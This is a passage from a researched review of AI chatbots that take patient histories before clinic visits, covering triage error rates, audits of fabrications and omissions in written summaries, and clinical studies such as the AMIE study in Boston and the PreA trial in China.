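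Unnecessary visits take up patients' time and money and lengthen the wait for people who are seriously ill. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found over-triage rates from 8% to 29% and under-triage rates from 2% to 17%. In one of the reviewed studies, 60% of the over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. In another, 53% of the patients whom the tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere, but others may have ignored the warning, and frequent false alarms would give them a reason to. Some clinicians who supervise these systems also worry about validating health anxiety too much.

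A model that makes fewer errors of one kind does not always make more of the other. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, and the study of late-life depression both report the rates of the two errors for several models.

| Test | Model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
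| Respiratory questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Respiratory questions | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Late-life depression | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Late-life depression | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

Some models seem to be better at telling urgent cases from harmless ones. In both tests, the models with less under-triage also had less over-triage, although the differences in over-triage are small enough to be chance. If the models differed only in caution, those with the least under-triage would have the most over-triage. The averages also don't show how the models did on the cases that matter most. Among the high-risk respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22%.

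Making a given model more cautious causes more false alarms than these percentages suggest, because most people who ask about symptoms do not have an emergency. Suppose that 2% of them do, and that a chatbot under-triages 8% of those and over-triages 5% of everyone else. (The 2% is invented, and the error rates are close to ChatGPT-5.5's on respiratory questions.) Among 10,000 users, the chatbot misses 16 emergencies and sends 490 people to more urgent care than they need. If extra caution halved the misses but doubled the false alarms, it would catch eight more emergencies but make 490 more unnecessary referrals, or about 61 for each emergency caught. The extra caution would do slightly more harm than good at the 50-to-1 ratio of harms in the earlier worked example.

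More information can reduce over-triage without clearly changing under-triage. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding examination findings and test results cut over-triage of non-urgent cases from 95% to 34%. For example, the model usually told a patient with a mild sore throat to see a doctor, but it always recommended staying at home when it was also given a negative strep test. Under-triage of emergencies was 47% without the extra findings and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients at home rarely have such results, so researchers would need to run the same comparison with facts a chatbot can get by asking, such as whether the pain stops at rest.

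## Audits of the written summary

Even if a chatbot asks every necessary question, a wrong summary can leave the physician badly informed, because a busy physician is likely to read the summary and skip the transcript.

### From conversation to note

After a typical interview, the software gives an LLM the transcript and a template with headings such as present complaint, medicines, allergies and family history, and the LLM writes the note. Some systems instead update a draft after every answer. Either way, the note leaves out most of the conversation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes averaged 29.

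The model has to decide which facts matter, put everyday language into medical terms and find something to write under each heading. It can go wrong at any of these steps. Suppose that the 58-year-old man with "indigestion" had also told the chatbot, when it asked about medicines, that he took omeprazole for a stomach ulcer ten years ago. These are some of the ways a summary could misreport the conversation:

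| Error | In the conversation | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped fact | The discomfort comes on when he walks uphill | "Three weeks of indigestion" |
| Lost negation | Antacids have not helped | "Relieved by antacids" |
| Changed qualifier | It happens "mostly" on the hill | "Occasionally on exertion" |
| Wrong date | It began "about three weeks" ago | "Onset 14 November" |
| Past illness merged with the present one | He had an ulcer ten years ago and took omeprazole for it | "Stomach ulcer, taking omeprazole" |
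| Unasked item recorded as denied | The chatbot never asked about his family | "Denies family history of heart disease" |
| Invented detail | He said nothing about meals | "Worse after meals" |

The false denial may be the most dangerous line in the table. If the summary had no entry for family history, the physician could ask about it, but "denies" looks like an answer, which gives the physician a reason not to ask. In *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, Sorin and Klang (2026) recommend that a summary list unanswered questions and record a symptom as denied only if the patient denied it. In *Beyond the Individual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a similar rule into an intake system, which keeps asking until every required field contains an answer or the patient has said that the information is unavailable.

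Small changes in wording can matter too. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary of a patient's records that changed "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, to "severe". In an example from Sorin and Klang, a patient says "I think this is anxiety" and the summary reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety". Similarly, when a summary opens with "indigestion", the physician cannot tell that the word was the patient's own guess.

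### Counting the errors

Auditors usually look for fabrications by checking whether the transcript supports each sentence of the summary. They then look for omissions by checking whether each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript made it into the summary. Some auditors also grade each error by the harm it could cause the patient if nobody corrected it.

Another method counts facts instead of sentences and reports two percentages:

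$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{supported facts in the summary}}{\text{all facts in the summary}}$$

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{relevant facts that reached the summary}}{\text{all relevant facts the patient stated}}$$

Fabrications lower precision and omissions lower recall. Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$.

In the original version of the "indigestion" conversation, without the ulcer, the man gave eight relevant facts: indigestion, about three weeks, the hill, no relief from antacids, the tightness, no chest pain, and his answers about medicines and smoking. The summary read: "58-year-old man with three weeks of indigestion, worse after meals. No relief from antacids. No chest pain." Apart from his age and sex, the summary contains five statements, and the conversation supports all of them except "worse after meals". Precision is 4/5,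 or 80%, recall is 4/8, or 50%, and F1 is about 62%.

A summary that kept the hill and the tightness but dropped the duration and the antacids would also have a recall of 50%, but it would be far more useful to the physician, so auditors need severity grades as well. "No chest pain" also scores as correct because the man said it, even though he was answering a leading question.

Recall depends on which facts the auditor counts. The summary included four of the eight facts that came up in the interview, a recall of 50%, which measures only the writing of the summary. A full case record would add two facts that the chatbot never asked about, the relief at rest and the father's heart attack. Recall would then be four out of ten, or 40%, which measures the whole interview.

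The fabrication rate depends just as much on the unit counted. If a note has five facts in three sentences, and only "worse after meals" is fabricated, the rate is 20% by fact, 33% by sentence and 100% by note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and some of that range probably comes from differences in what researchers counted. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

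Clinicians' notes are too unreliable to be the standard for judging an AI summary of the same consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An AI summary scored against such a note could lose points for correctly including a fact that the clinician left out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, an audit of seven commercial products, used a human-checked transcript as its standard, partly because human-written summaries vary so much.

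### The CREOLA audit

Asgari and colleagues' study is usually called the CREOLA audit, after the software its reviewers used to label errors. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts, mostly to compare prompts and ways of producing a note with GPT-4. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

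| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Judged major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely than omissions to harm patients, because a larger share of them were major. This is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also understates the loss of clinical information, because it is a share of everything said, including greetings and small talk, not just the clinically relevant facts.

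Of the fabrications, 43% were details that appeared nowhere in the conversation, and 30% contradicted something in it, as "relieved by antacids" does in the example. Another 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause that nobody had stated.

The pooled rates do not describe any one system, because they include an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves and another in which researchers gave the model a deliberately bad note to repair. The results also varied widely with the instructions. One set of 25 notes contained 4 major fabrications and 24 major omissions. The researchers then changed the prompt to tell the model, among other things, to include all important negative findings, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, preserve quantities and mark missing information as unknown. The revised prompt produced 1 major fabrication and 10 major omissions.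 A series of similar prompt changes for a different type of note reduced major omissions from 61 to 0.

Another change that seemed just as sensible had the opposite effect. When the researchers had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, the 25 notes contained 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions. Developers therefore need to repeat the audit after each change. They should also use new transcripts for the final test, since a prompt refined on 25 conversations may do worse on others.

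The researchers say their best versions made fewer errors than human note-takers. They base this mainly on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by clinicians. If minor omissions are included, notes generated with the improved prompt left out an average of 3.4 facts, only slightly fewer than four, and the two studies used different reviewers. In the audit's own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

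### From doctor-led to AI-led interviews

Most of these consultations used actors as patients, and doctors led all of them. The audit therefore did not test whether an AI system would have asked the right questions. But a model that summarises an AI-led interview has much the same writing task, so the same kinds of error should occur.

Error rates may well be higher in pre-visit summaries of chatbot interviews than in notes of doctors' consultations. A doctor who hears "sort of tight, hard to describe" will often ask for more detail, which gives the model a clearer answer to record. Chatbots have been worse at following up, as the walk-in clinic study found with GPT-4, and a vague answer leaves the model more room to guess. The doctor who led a consultation can also correct the note from memory, which the reader of a pre-visit summary cannot do.

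The location of errors in the CREOLA audit suggests that omissions are a bigger worry than fabrications for pre-visit interviews. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem and 35% concerned past illness, medicines, allergies, family or social history, all of which a pre-visit interview is meant to collect. Major fabrications were most common in the plan for tests and treatment, which a history-only summary doesn't include.

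### How strict the reviewer is

A newer audit shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, products that write notes from recorded consultations. Each scribe documented the same 142 consultations, which were again conversations between clinicians and patients, some recorded with actors and some written by the researchers. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that the researchers confirmed when they checked.

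Many of the errors were in the parts of a history that a chatbot would collect. One note halved the dose of a painkiller, and another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date. One product recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Another note said that a patient with inflamed knees had denied swelling and redness. Two of the products reported physical examination findings even though the consultations were by telephone. A chatbot cannot examine patients either, so its summaries could contain the same error.

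The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding errors that involved invented identities or dates, 24.8% of the notes had an error.

Fox and colleagues used one LLM to search notes for possible errors and two to review what it found. They told the reviewing models to reject a suspected error whenever they could defend doing so, and only 618 of 5,898 remained after review. When the researchers repeated the review on a sample with a more lenient instruction, using the same notes and models, the share of suspected errors that remained rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

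The researchers also showed samples to two clinicians. One upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and the other upheld all 12. The samples also included 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians thought all 13 were real. The 31.3% is therefore probably an underestimate by ordinary clinical standards, unless the clinicians were inclined to agree with whatever they were asked to check.

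Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The strict standard may explain much of this gap. Using LLMs to find errors may also contribute, since Fox and colleagues found in their companion study that machine graders were fairly good at spotting added or altered facts but close to chance on omissions.

### Summaries of AI-led interviews

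Studies of AI-led interviews usually report ratings or overall scores, which makes it harder to tell what went wrong in the interviews. Steinbuch, de Vos-Hillebrand and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of agentic AI and Physicians in Taking Clinical History*, built a system that checks after each answer whether the history is complete and relevant, and asks follow-up questions until it has enough detail. It then writes a summary for the patient's record, a differential diagnosis and a list of recommended tests. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 3 on simulated patients from 52 published case reports and 20 scenarios of their own. Three blinded physicians assessed the results, and accuracy and F1 scores for relevant history items were above 85% with all three models.

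This is a good result, but a summary with an F1 score of 85% could still be missing about a quarter of the relevant facts, because a summary with no fabrications needs a recall of only 74% to reach that score. The score also doesn't separate errors in the interview from errors in the writing. When a fact from the case is missing, the system may have failed to ask about it or may have left it out of the summary, and developers would need to fix these problems in different places. The simulated patients may also have been easier to interview than real ones, and the models may have seen some of the published cases in training.

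PCP-Bot is a voice chatbot that runs on GPT-4o and interviews patients before a primary care visit. To test it, researchers without medical training played patients from ten invented cases, producing 30 conversations and 30 summaries (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PCP-Bot*). Ten practising physicians rated the summaries on five-point scales. The average ratings were 4.07 for both relevance and readability, 3.99 for usefulness, 3.94 for coherence and 3.88 for comprehensiveness.

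Physicians rated longer summaries as more useful and more comprehensive, but both correlations were a modest 0.39, so length accounted for only about 15% of the variation in each rating. The summaries were also fairly similar in length, with a median of 148 words and half of them between about 133 and 162. An extra sentence or two may therefore help, but the study can't show whether physicians would prefer 300 words. A long summary can also seem complete even if it leaves out the most important fact.

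When patients said more, the summaries tended to be rated less relevant (a correlation of −0.39). The model may have kept too much of the extra material. If so, talkative patients would get worse summaries. This is worth testing in a larger study, since this one had only 30 conversations based on ten cases.

Rao and colleagues describe the hallucination rate as low, with an average of 0.51. If this is a count per summary, there was about one unsupported statement for every two summaries, similar to the CREOLA audit's 0.4 per note. The physicians were less enthusiastic about the tool than about its summaries, giving it an average of 61 for usefulness. The people who played the patients gave it an average of 97 for ease of use.

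Audits of summaries from AI interviews with real patients are much rarer. The largest is part of Tan and colleagues' study of visit preparation in the Google Health app. Primary care clinicians read 272 completed conversations alongside their summaries and rated both on five-point scales. The table shows how often they rated comprehensiveness 4 or 5.

| | Preparation agent | Minimally prompted chatbot |
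|---|---|---|
| Gathering context from the patient | 74.6% | 63.9% |
| Summary | 93.7% | 85.5% |

For both systems, the clinicians were more often satisfied with the summary than with the questioning. A summary can include everything said in a conversation even when the system didn't ask enough, and this seems to have happened fairly often. The comparison is a little unfair to the preparation agent, because its designers wanted it to collect only enough context to help the patient prepare, not a full history.

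The study provides weaker evidence about errors in the summaries. Only one reviewer assessed each conversation, and readers cannot tell from a rating of 4 whether the summary contained a wrong date or a false denial. The reviewers also saw only completed conversations, although 42% of the 866 in the study ended early. Some of those users may have left because the questions were repetitive or missed their concern.

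Smaller studies with real patients have found both omissions and errors. Sorin and Klang describe a pilot in a paediatric emergency department, where 31 patients or caregivers gave their histories to ChatGPT while they waited. Physicians rated the summaries favourably but noticed that details about previous visits were missing. The Boston clinic study of AMIE recorded an error in the date of a patient's surgery. Neither example gives an error rate, so a sentence-by-sentence audit of summaries from real AI-led interviews would be valuable.

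### Reading the summary back to the patient

The patient is the only other participant in an AI-led interview, so asking the patient to check the summary is an obvious safeguard. This check should work best for errors about things the patient knows and can recognise. Sorin and Klang imagine a patient who has been tired for several months and has slept badly since changing shifts three weeks ago. The summary wrongly dates the tiredness to the shift change, and the patient corrects it. The man with "indigestion" could also correct "relieved by antacids" or the statement that he currently has an ulcer.

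If a summary says "denies family history of heart disease" when the chatbot never asked, a patient whose father had a heart attack might correct it when it is read back to him. A summary that left out family history would not prompt him to mention the heart attack, so a read-back should include the gaps, for example by telling the patient that the chatbot hasn't asked about heart disease in the family.

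The patient would probably miss other errors. He would approve "no chest pain", since that was his honest answer. He might not object that the summary leaves out the hill, because he doesn't know that discomfort on exertion is a warning sign. If the summary called breathlessness "dyspnoea", he might approve a sentence he didn't understand.

A patient may also come to believe an invented detail after reading it in a fluent summary, as the mock witnesses did in the false-memory experiment.

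Sorin and Klang therefore warn that a patient's approval does not prove that every detail is correct. They want researchers to check whether the system invited corrections, whether patients made them and whether the corrections reached the clinician. They report that people who tried another chatbot, P&P Care, during its development had difficulty correcting errors. They suggest letting patients make corrections by voice and then hear the revised sentence.

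Another reason for caution is that Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' ratings of the conversation and clinicians' ratings of its quality, so a patient can be satisfied with an interview that a clinician finds incomplete. However, the patients were rating how well prepared they felt, not checking facts. A direct test would put known errors into summaries and count how many of each type patients correct.

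The patient also has to see the same text as the physician. AMIE reads the history back during the conversation but writes the physician's summary afterwards, so the summary can contain errors that the patient had no chance to correct. Translation creates the same problem. Sorin and Klang recommend that patients check the summary in the language they used for the interview, even if the clinician receives a translation. That is better than asking them to check a text in a language they read poorly, but someone else then has to check the translation.

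## Studies in working clinics

In a clinic, unlike in a simulation, nobody has a list of the facts the interview should uncover, so an error is discovered only if a supervisor, a physician or the patient notices it, or if it later affects care. Error counts from clinics therefore depend heavily on who was watching and what the researchers asked them to record.

### The AMIE study in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE from April to November 2025 at Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center with about 40,000 patients. AMIE took each patient through five phases: intake, history taking, diagnostic validation (which ended with the read-back), delivery of an assessment, and wrap-up. It had no access to medical records, so it could learn about past illnesses and medicines only by asking.

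Many of the clinic's patients could not take part. Patients were eligible only if clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. They also had to have a single complaint, English as a primary language, and an account on the clinic's online portal. They needed a laptop or desktop computer because the supervision relied on screen sharing. The researchers excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board, and mental health complaints because earlier simulations had not validated AMIE for them.

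The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the 140 patients who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished it. Of the 14 who didn't finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, five ran into system failures, and two turned out to meet an exclusion criterion. In Tan and colleagues' study of the Google Health app, 42% of conversations ended early, but the Boston patients received $25 to $50 and had a physician on the call.

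That physician was one of seven internists, who watched each chat live with camera and microphone off. The supervisors had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

1. There was immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else.
2. The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
3. The supervisor saw potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
4. The patient asked to end the session.

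After the chat, the supervisor stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any errors. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working, and made no changes.

No supervisor stopped a patient's chat with AMIE. Ninety-eight of the 100 patients then kept their appointments. Of the other two, one had recovered and one could not have the telehealth visit under state law because they were outside Massachusetts. Both later saw their physicians and had not been harmed. Eight weeks after the visits, a panel of internists established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases and ranked it first in 55.

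In Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, points out that every patient's chat was closely supervised and followed by a call with the supervising doctor. She therefore thinks the study cannot show how safe AMIE would be without that oversight. The researchers say the evidence does not yet support autonomous use. The patients' ratings of AMIE are also harder to interpret because patients filled in the survey after the call, in which the physician may have just cleared up a confusing statement.

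### How often supervisors stepped in

The study's two versions, a preprint from March 2026 and a journal version from October, appear to count corrections differently. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The journal figures below come from news reports.

| | Preprint | *The Lancet*, as reported in the news |
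|---|---|---|
| Safety stops | 0 | 0 |
| Chats with a false statement by AMIE | 1 | 1 |
| Chats in which someone clarified or added clinical information | 2 | 5 |
| Chats that a physician rated "somewhat harmful" | 1 | 1 |

The false statement reported in the preprint was a surgery date that AMIE had wrongly placed in the future. The two clarifications are more worrying, although neither counted as a stop. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. This was probably a red-flag question that AMIE had missed or left unresolved. In the other, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care, which suggests that AMIE's safety advice was incomplete.

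Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the journal article counted "as many as six" chats that supervisors corrected or added to, three more than the preprint. The journal article may use a broader definition, since the preprint counted only remarks that supervisors made to patients during the chat or at its end. Neither news report explains the difference.

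Six of 98 is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. This is not an error rate, because the supervisors did not work from a list of questions AMIE should have asked, and a supervisor who also missed a question would not have added it.

In the chat that a physician rated "somewhat harmful", AMIE listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and the patient became anxious, according to Hits Radio. Listing cancer was an error only if the patient's symptoms did not justify it.

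### What zero stops can establish

If each conversation has a probability $p$ of needing a stop, and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no stops in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 conversations, the upper bound is 2.95%, or about one conversation in 34. At that rate, the clinic would have had about 43 stops if it had used AMIE for all 1,452 urgent care visits.

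| Conversations without a stop | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row also applies to the Boston study, because after 50 of its 100 conversations the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, which is plausible, but without that assumption the bound for each version is about 6%.

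The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. Because clinic staff had screened out emergencies, no participant needed a referral to emergency care. The study therefore gives no evidence about how often AMIE would under-triage a real emergency. Some supervisors were concerned about triage accuracy in urgent cases.

A more basic problem is that stops are a poor signal of missed questions. Suppose the 58-year-old man with "indigestion" had talked to AMIE under supervision, and it had never asked whether the tightness went away at rest. He would have been calm and willing to continue, and nothing he typed would have suggested immediate danger. The supervisor could have stopped the session only under the third criterion, potential for clinical harm, and only after noticing that AMIE had not asked the question.

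If supervisors recognise only a fraction $s$ of the dangerous conversations, the upper bound on dangerous conversations rises to about $3\%/s$, which is 6% if they recognise half and 15% if they recognise one in five. A supervisor who noticed the gap could also ask the man the question at the end of the chat, and the number of stops would still be zero.

### Gaps in AMIE's histories

The study's physician ratings are more informative about missed questions. Eight internists, all co-authors of the study, read the transcripts, and three of them rated each conversation. They rated the past medical history unfavourably in two of 98 cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. In 43 cases, they judged it acceptable that AMIE had left out family history.

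These numbers are much lower than those from Niu and colleagues' simulations, where every model omitted past medical history in at least 62% of consultations. AMIE may well take better histories, since it keeps a list of gaps in its information and did not have to finish within 15 turns. But the grading standards also differed. The grader in the simulations worked from a list of specific faults, while the Boston physicians used general rubrics, some designed for assessing trainees, which make a missing question easier to overlook.

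The researchers used the median of the three physicians' ratings, which also hides some disagreement. A history counted as unfavourable only if at least two physicians rated it that way, so a case was left out of the count if only one physician noticed a missing question. Reporting the lowest of the three ratings as well would better show how many histories had a possible gap.

Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's internal list of diagnoses after each turn. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not the final list was correct, and neither its confidence nor its entropy was associated with accuracy. More questions improved the list only in conversations that ended with a correct diagnosis. Ending the interview once AMIE was confident enough would therefore not have protected against stopping with the wrong diagnosis.

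Some gaps may have arisen because patients withheld information. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. A patient with such doubts might not mention heavy drinking, for example, and the transcript would not show the omission.

The patient's own physician was the last person who could catch an error, but often had not read AMIE's output. Physicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary, so they are known to have read AMIE's output in only 44 visits (45% of the total). AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the physician. When a resident saw the patient, the transcript went only to the resident and not to the attending physician who oversaw the resident's plan.

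A physician who doesn't read the summary can't be misled by it. But the patient has still seen AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, and the physician can't correct that list without knowing what is on it.

Physicians who had read AMIE's output found it helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 visits, and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25. In interviews, they said their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. This saves time when the history is good, but it makes a missed question more dangerous, because a physician who is checking recorded facts has less reason to look for new ones. Some supervisors warned of this risk and advised physicians not to fixate on AMIE's first explanation.

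### The PreA trial

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China. The trial was much larger than the Boston study and, unlike it, had a comparison group. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. The researchers built PreA, a chatbot that runs on a small OpenAI model, to take the history before the consultation and write a referral report with one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

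A study of PreA analysed 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. One group used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a control group did not use it. The specialists read PreA's report on the patient's phone just before the consultation, which was meant to keep them from copying it into their notes.

| Average time | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to the chatbot | 3.5 minutes | – |
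| Specialist reads the report | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Consultation | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA. After accounting for the extra reading time, specialists saved about a minute per patient, while each patient spent about two minutes more answering questions. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) similarly argues that part of the saving is work moved from the physician to the patient.

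A shorter consultation is harmless if the specialist skips only questions that PreA has already asked. But if the specialist also skips questions because the report looks complete, PreA's omissions can directly affect the decision. The trial's results don't show which happened, and 15 seconds is little time to notice what is missing from a report.

The evidence on report quality is weaker than the evidence on time. In an analysis planned after the trial, blinded raters compared PreA's reports with the notes that specialists wrote afterwards. The reports and notes agreed on the history in 65.8% of cases, the diagnosis in 66.7% and the tests in 70.7%. They disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. In the remaining cases, roughly a quarter to a third, the specialist had written nothing to compare with the report.

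Agreement with the specialists' notes is a doubtful measure of accuracy, because the specialists had read PreA's report before writing them. It is even less useful for finding missed questions. If neither PreA nor the specialist asked about a family history of heart disease, the report and the note would still agree.

The raters also scored PreA's histories at 4.73 out of 5 and the specialists' at 2.93. They scored only cases where PreA's report and the specialist's note agreed or the note was blank. This excluded the disagreements, where PreA was most likely to be wrong, and a blank note was unlikely to score well. Basu adds that hurried notes and structured reports serve different purposes, and that a more complete report is not necessarily more correct.

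Tao and colleagues also tested whether specialists were adopting PreA's conclusions. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes about PreA patients from notes about control patients, and the researchers found no significant difference in any of five parts of the notes, including the history. This is some evidence that the specialists weren't copying PreA. But it also means that any extra history PreA collected did not detectably change the specialists' notes, though they may have used it without writing it down.

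The trial did not measure harm. The outcomes Basu lists as missing include adverse events, repeat visits, the time to a correct diagnosis, and diagnostic accuracy against an independent standard. Basu thinks future trials should also count how often the chatbot omits an important finding, reports an unsupported one, or fixes the physician's attention on its own suggestion. If the researchers kept the conversations, they could still check a sample of the 1,380 PreA interviews for important omissions and unsupported findings.

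Basu is also sceptical of the trial's ratings. Specialists rated the reports 3.69 out of 5 for their value in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 in the control group, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any structured report would do better.

Results were about the same whether or not staff helped the patients, and Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that PreA can operate autonomously. But by their description, the staff gave guidance and technical support and had no stated role in checking the history for errors. The comparison is therefore good evidence that patients could use PreA without help, but it provides little evidence about whether someone should review its questions.

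Before the trial, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from rural and community clinics, then compared it with the original on 300 simulated patients. The original scored 4.56 out of 5 for history taking and the copy scored 3.86. The copy left out questions that guidelines recommend and took on the unfriendly tone of some of the doctors. The recorded consultations were very short, with averages between about 1.6 and 4 minutes. Developers who train a chatbot on ordinary consultations to make it sound natural may also teach it to leave out important questions, as busy doctors do.

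### Mo and other live services

Mo is a chatbot in the medical chat service of Alan, a French health insurer that covered about 700,000 people in October 2024. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) reports that physicians rated 95% of Mo's conversations good or excellent and none potentially dangerous overall. According to Brodeur and colleagues, Alan requires a physician to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes.

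This arrangement falls between live supervision and review after the interview. The physician can correct a bad reply soon after Mo sends it, but the patient may already have read it. A fifteen-minute delay would rarely matter for a rash, but a patient who reads that chest tightness is nothing to worry about might close the app before the correction arrives.

Rating each reply should work reasonably well for detecting leading questions and false reassurance, because both are visible in what the chatbot wrote. It is less suitable for detecting missed questions, because the physician would have to keep track of what the chatbot had not yet asked, and a rating of "good" does not show whether the physician did so.

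Brodeur and colleagues describe several other forms of oversight. Staff monitor every response from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate or raises an immediate safety concern. Hippocratic AI's agents do only low-risk, non-diagnostic work and can hand a conversation over to a nurse. Researchers have also evaluated an intake system for virtual urgent care that combines older machine-learning models with rules. They compared its recommendations for past visits with the physicians' final ones, which tests the system's advice more than the questions it asks patients.

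Sorin and Klang describe one study that did count items in the history. At a spine clinic, Spine-GPT questioned patients in the waiting area and wrote summaries for the surgeon. The recorded histories were more complete on an 18-item assessment, but the study was small and not randomised, and its report gives inconsistent numbers of patients. A spine clinic is also an easier setting than general practice because the patient's problem is fairly specific. For failures to follow up on individual answers, the small walk-in clinic comparison near Toronto is still more informative than either the Boston study or the PreA trial.

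Sorin and Klang propose a way to measure missed concerns directly. Before the AI interview, researchers would ask each patient a neutral question such as "What would you like to discuss today?" They would keep the answer from the AI, then compare it with the conversation, the summary and the physician's assessment. The primary outcome would be the share of patients whose main symptom or concern the summary omitted or got wrong. The study would include patients who quit the interview, since they may be the ones for whom the chatbot worked worst.

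The researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether AI adds to disagreement about the main complaint, because people also disagree about it without AI. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency department patients in which the patient and the physician described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases.

This design would catch many of the concerns the AI missed, but not every question it failed to ask. The man with "indigestion" would have written only "indigestion" on his list and left out his father's heart attack. To find such omissions, a clinician would also have to interview a sample of the patients again, preferably without having read the history the AI took.

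### The patients these studies leave out

| Patients | AMIE in Boston | PreA in China |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of other languages | Excluded unless English was their primary language | The trial took place in Chinese-language hospitals |
| No suitable device | Needed a laptop or desktop computer | Needed a mobile phone |
| Psychiatric problems | Excluded as a main complaint | Excluded |
| Pregnant | Excluded | Not a listed exclusion |
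| Over 80 | Eligible | Excluded |
| Low literacy | Eligible, but had to read and type | Eligible, with voice input available |

The 3% bound does not apply to the excluded groups. For example, the Boston study included no conversations in other languages, so its results are compatible with any rate of dangerous errors in those conversations. Several of these groups are also more likely to be affected by the weaknesses found in other experiments.

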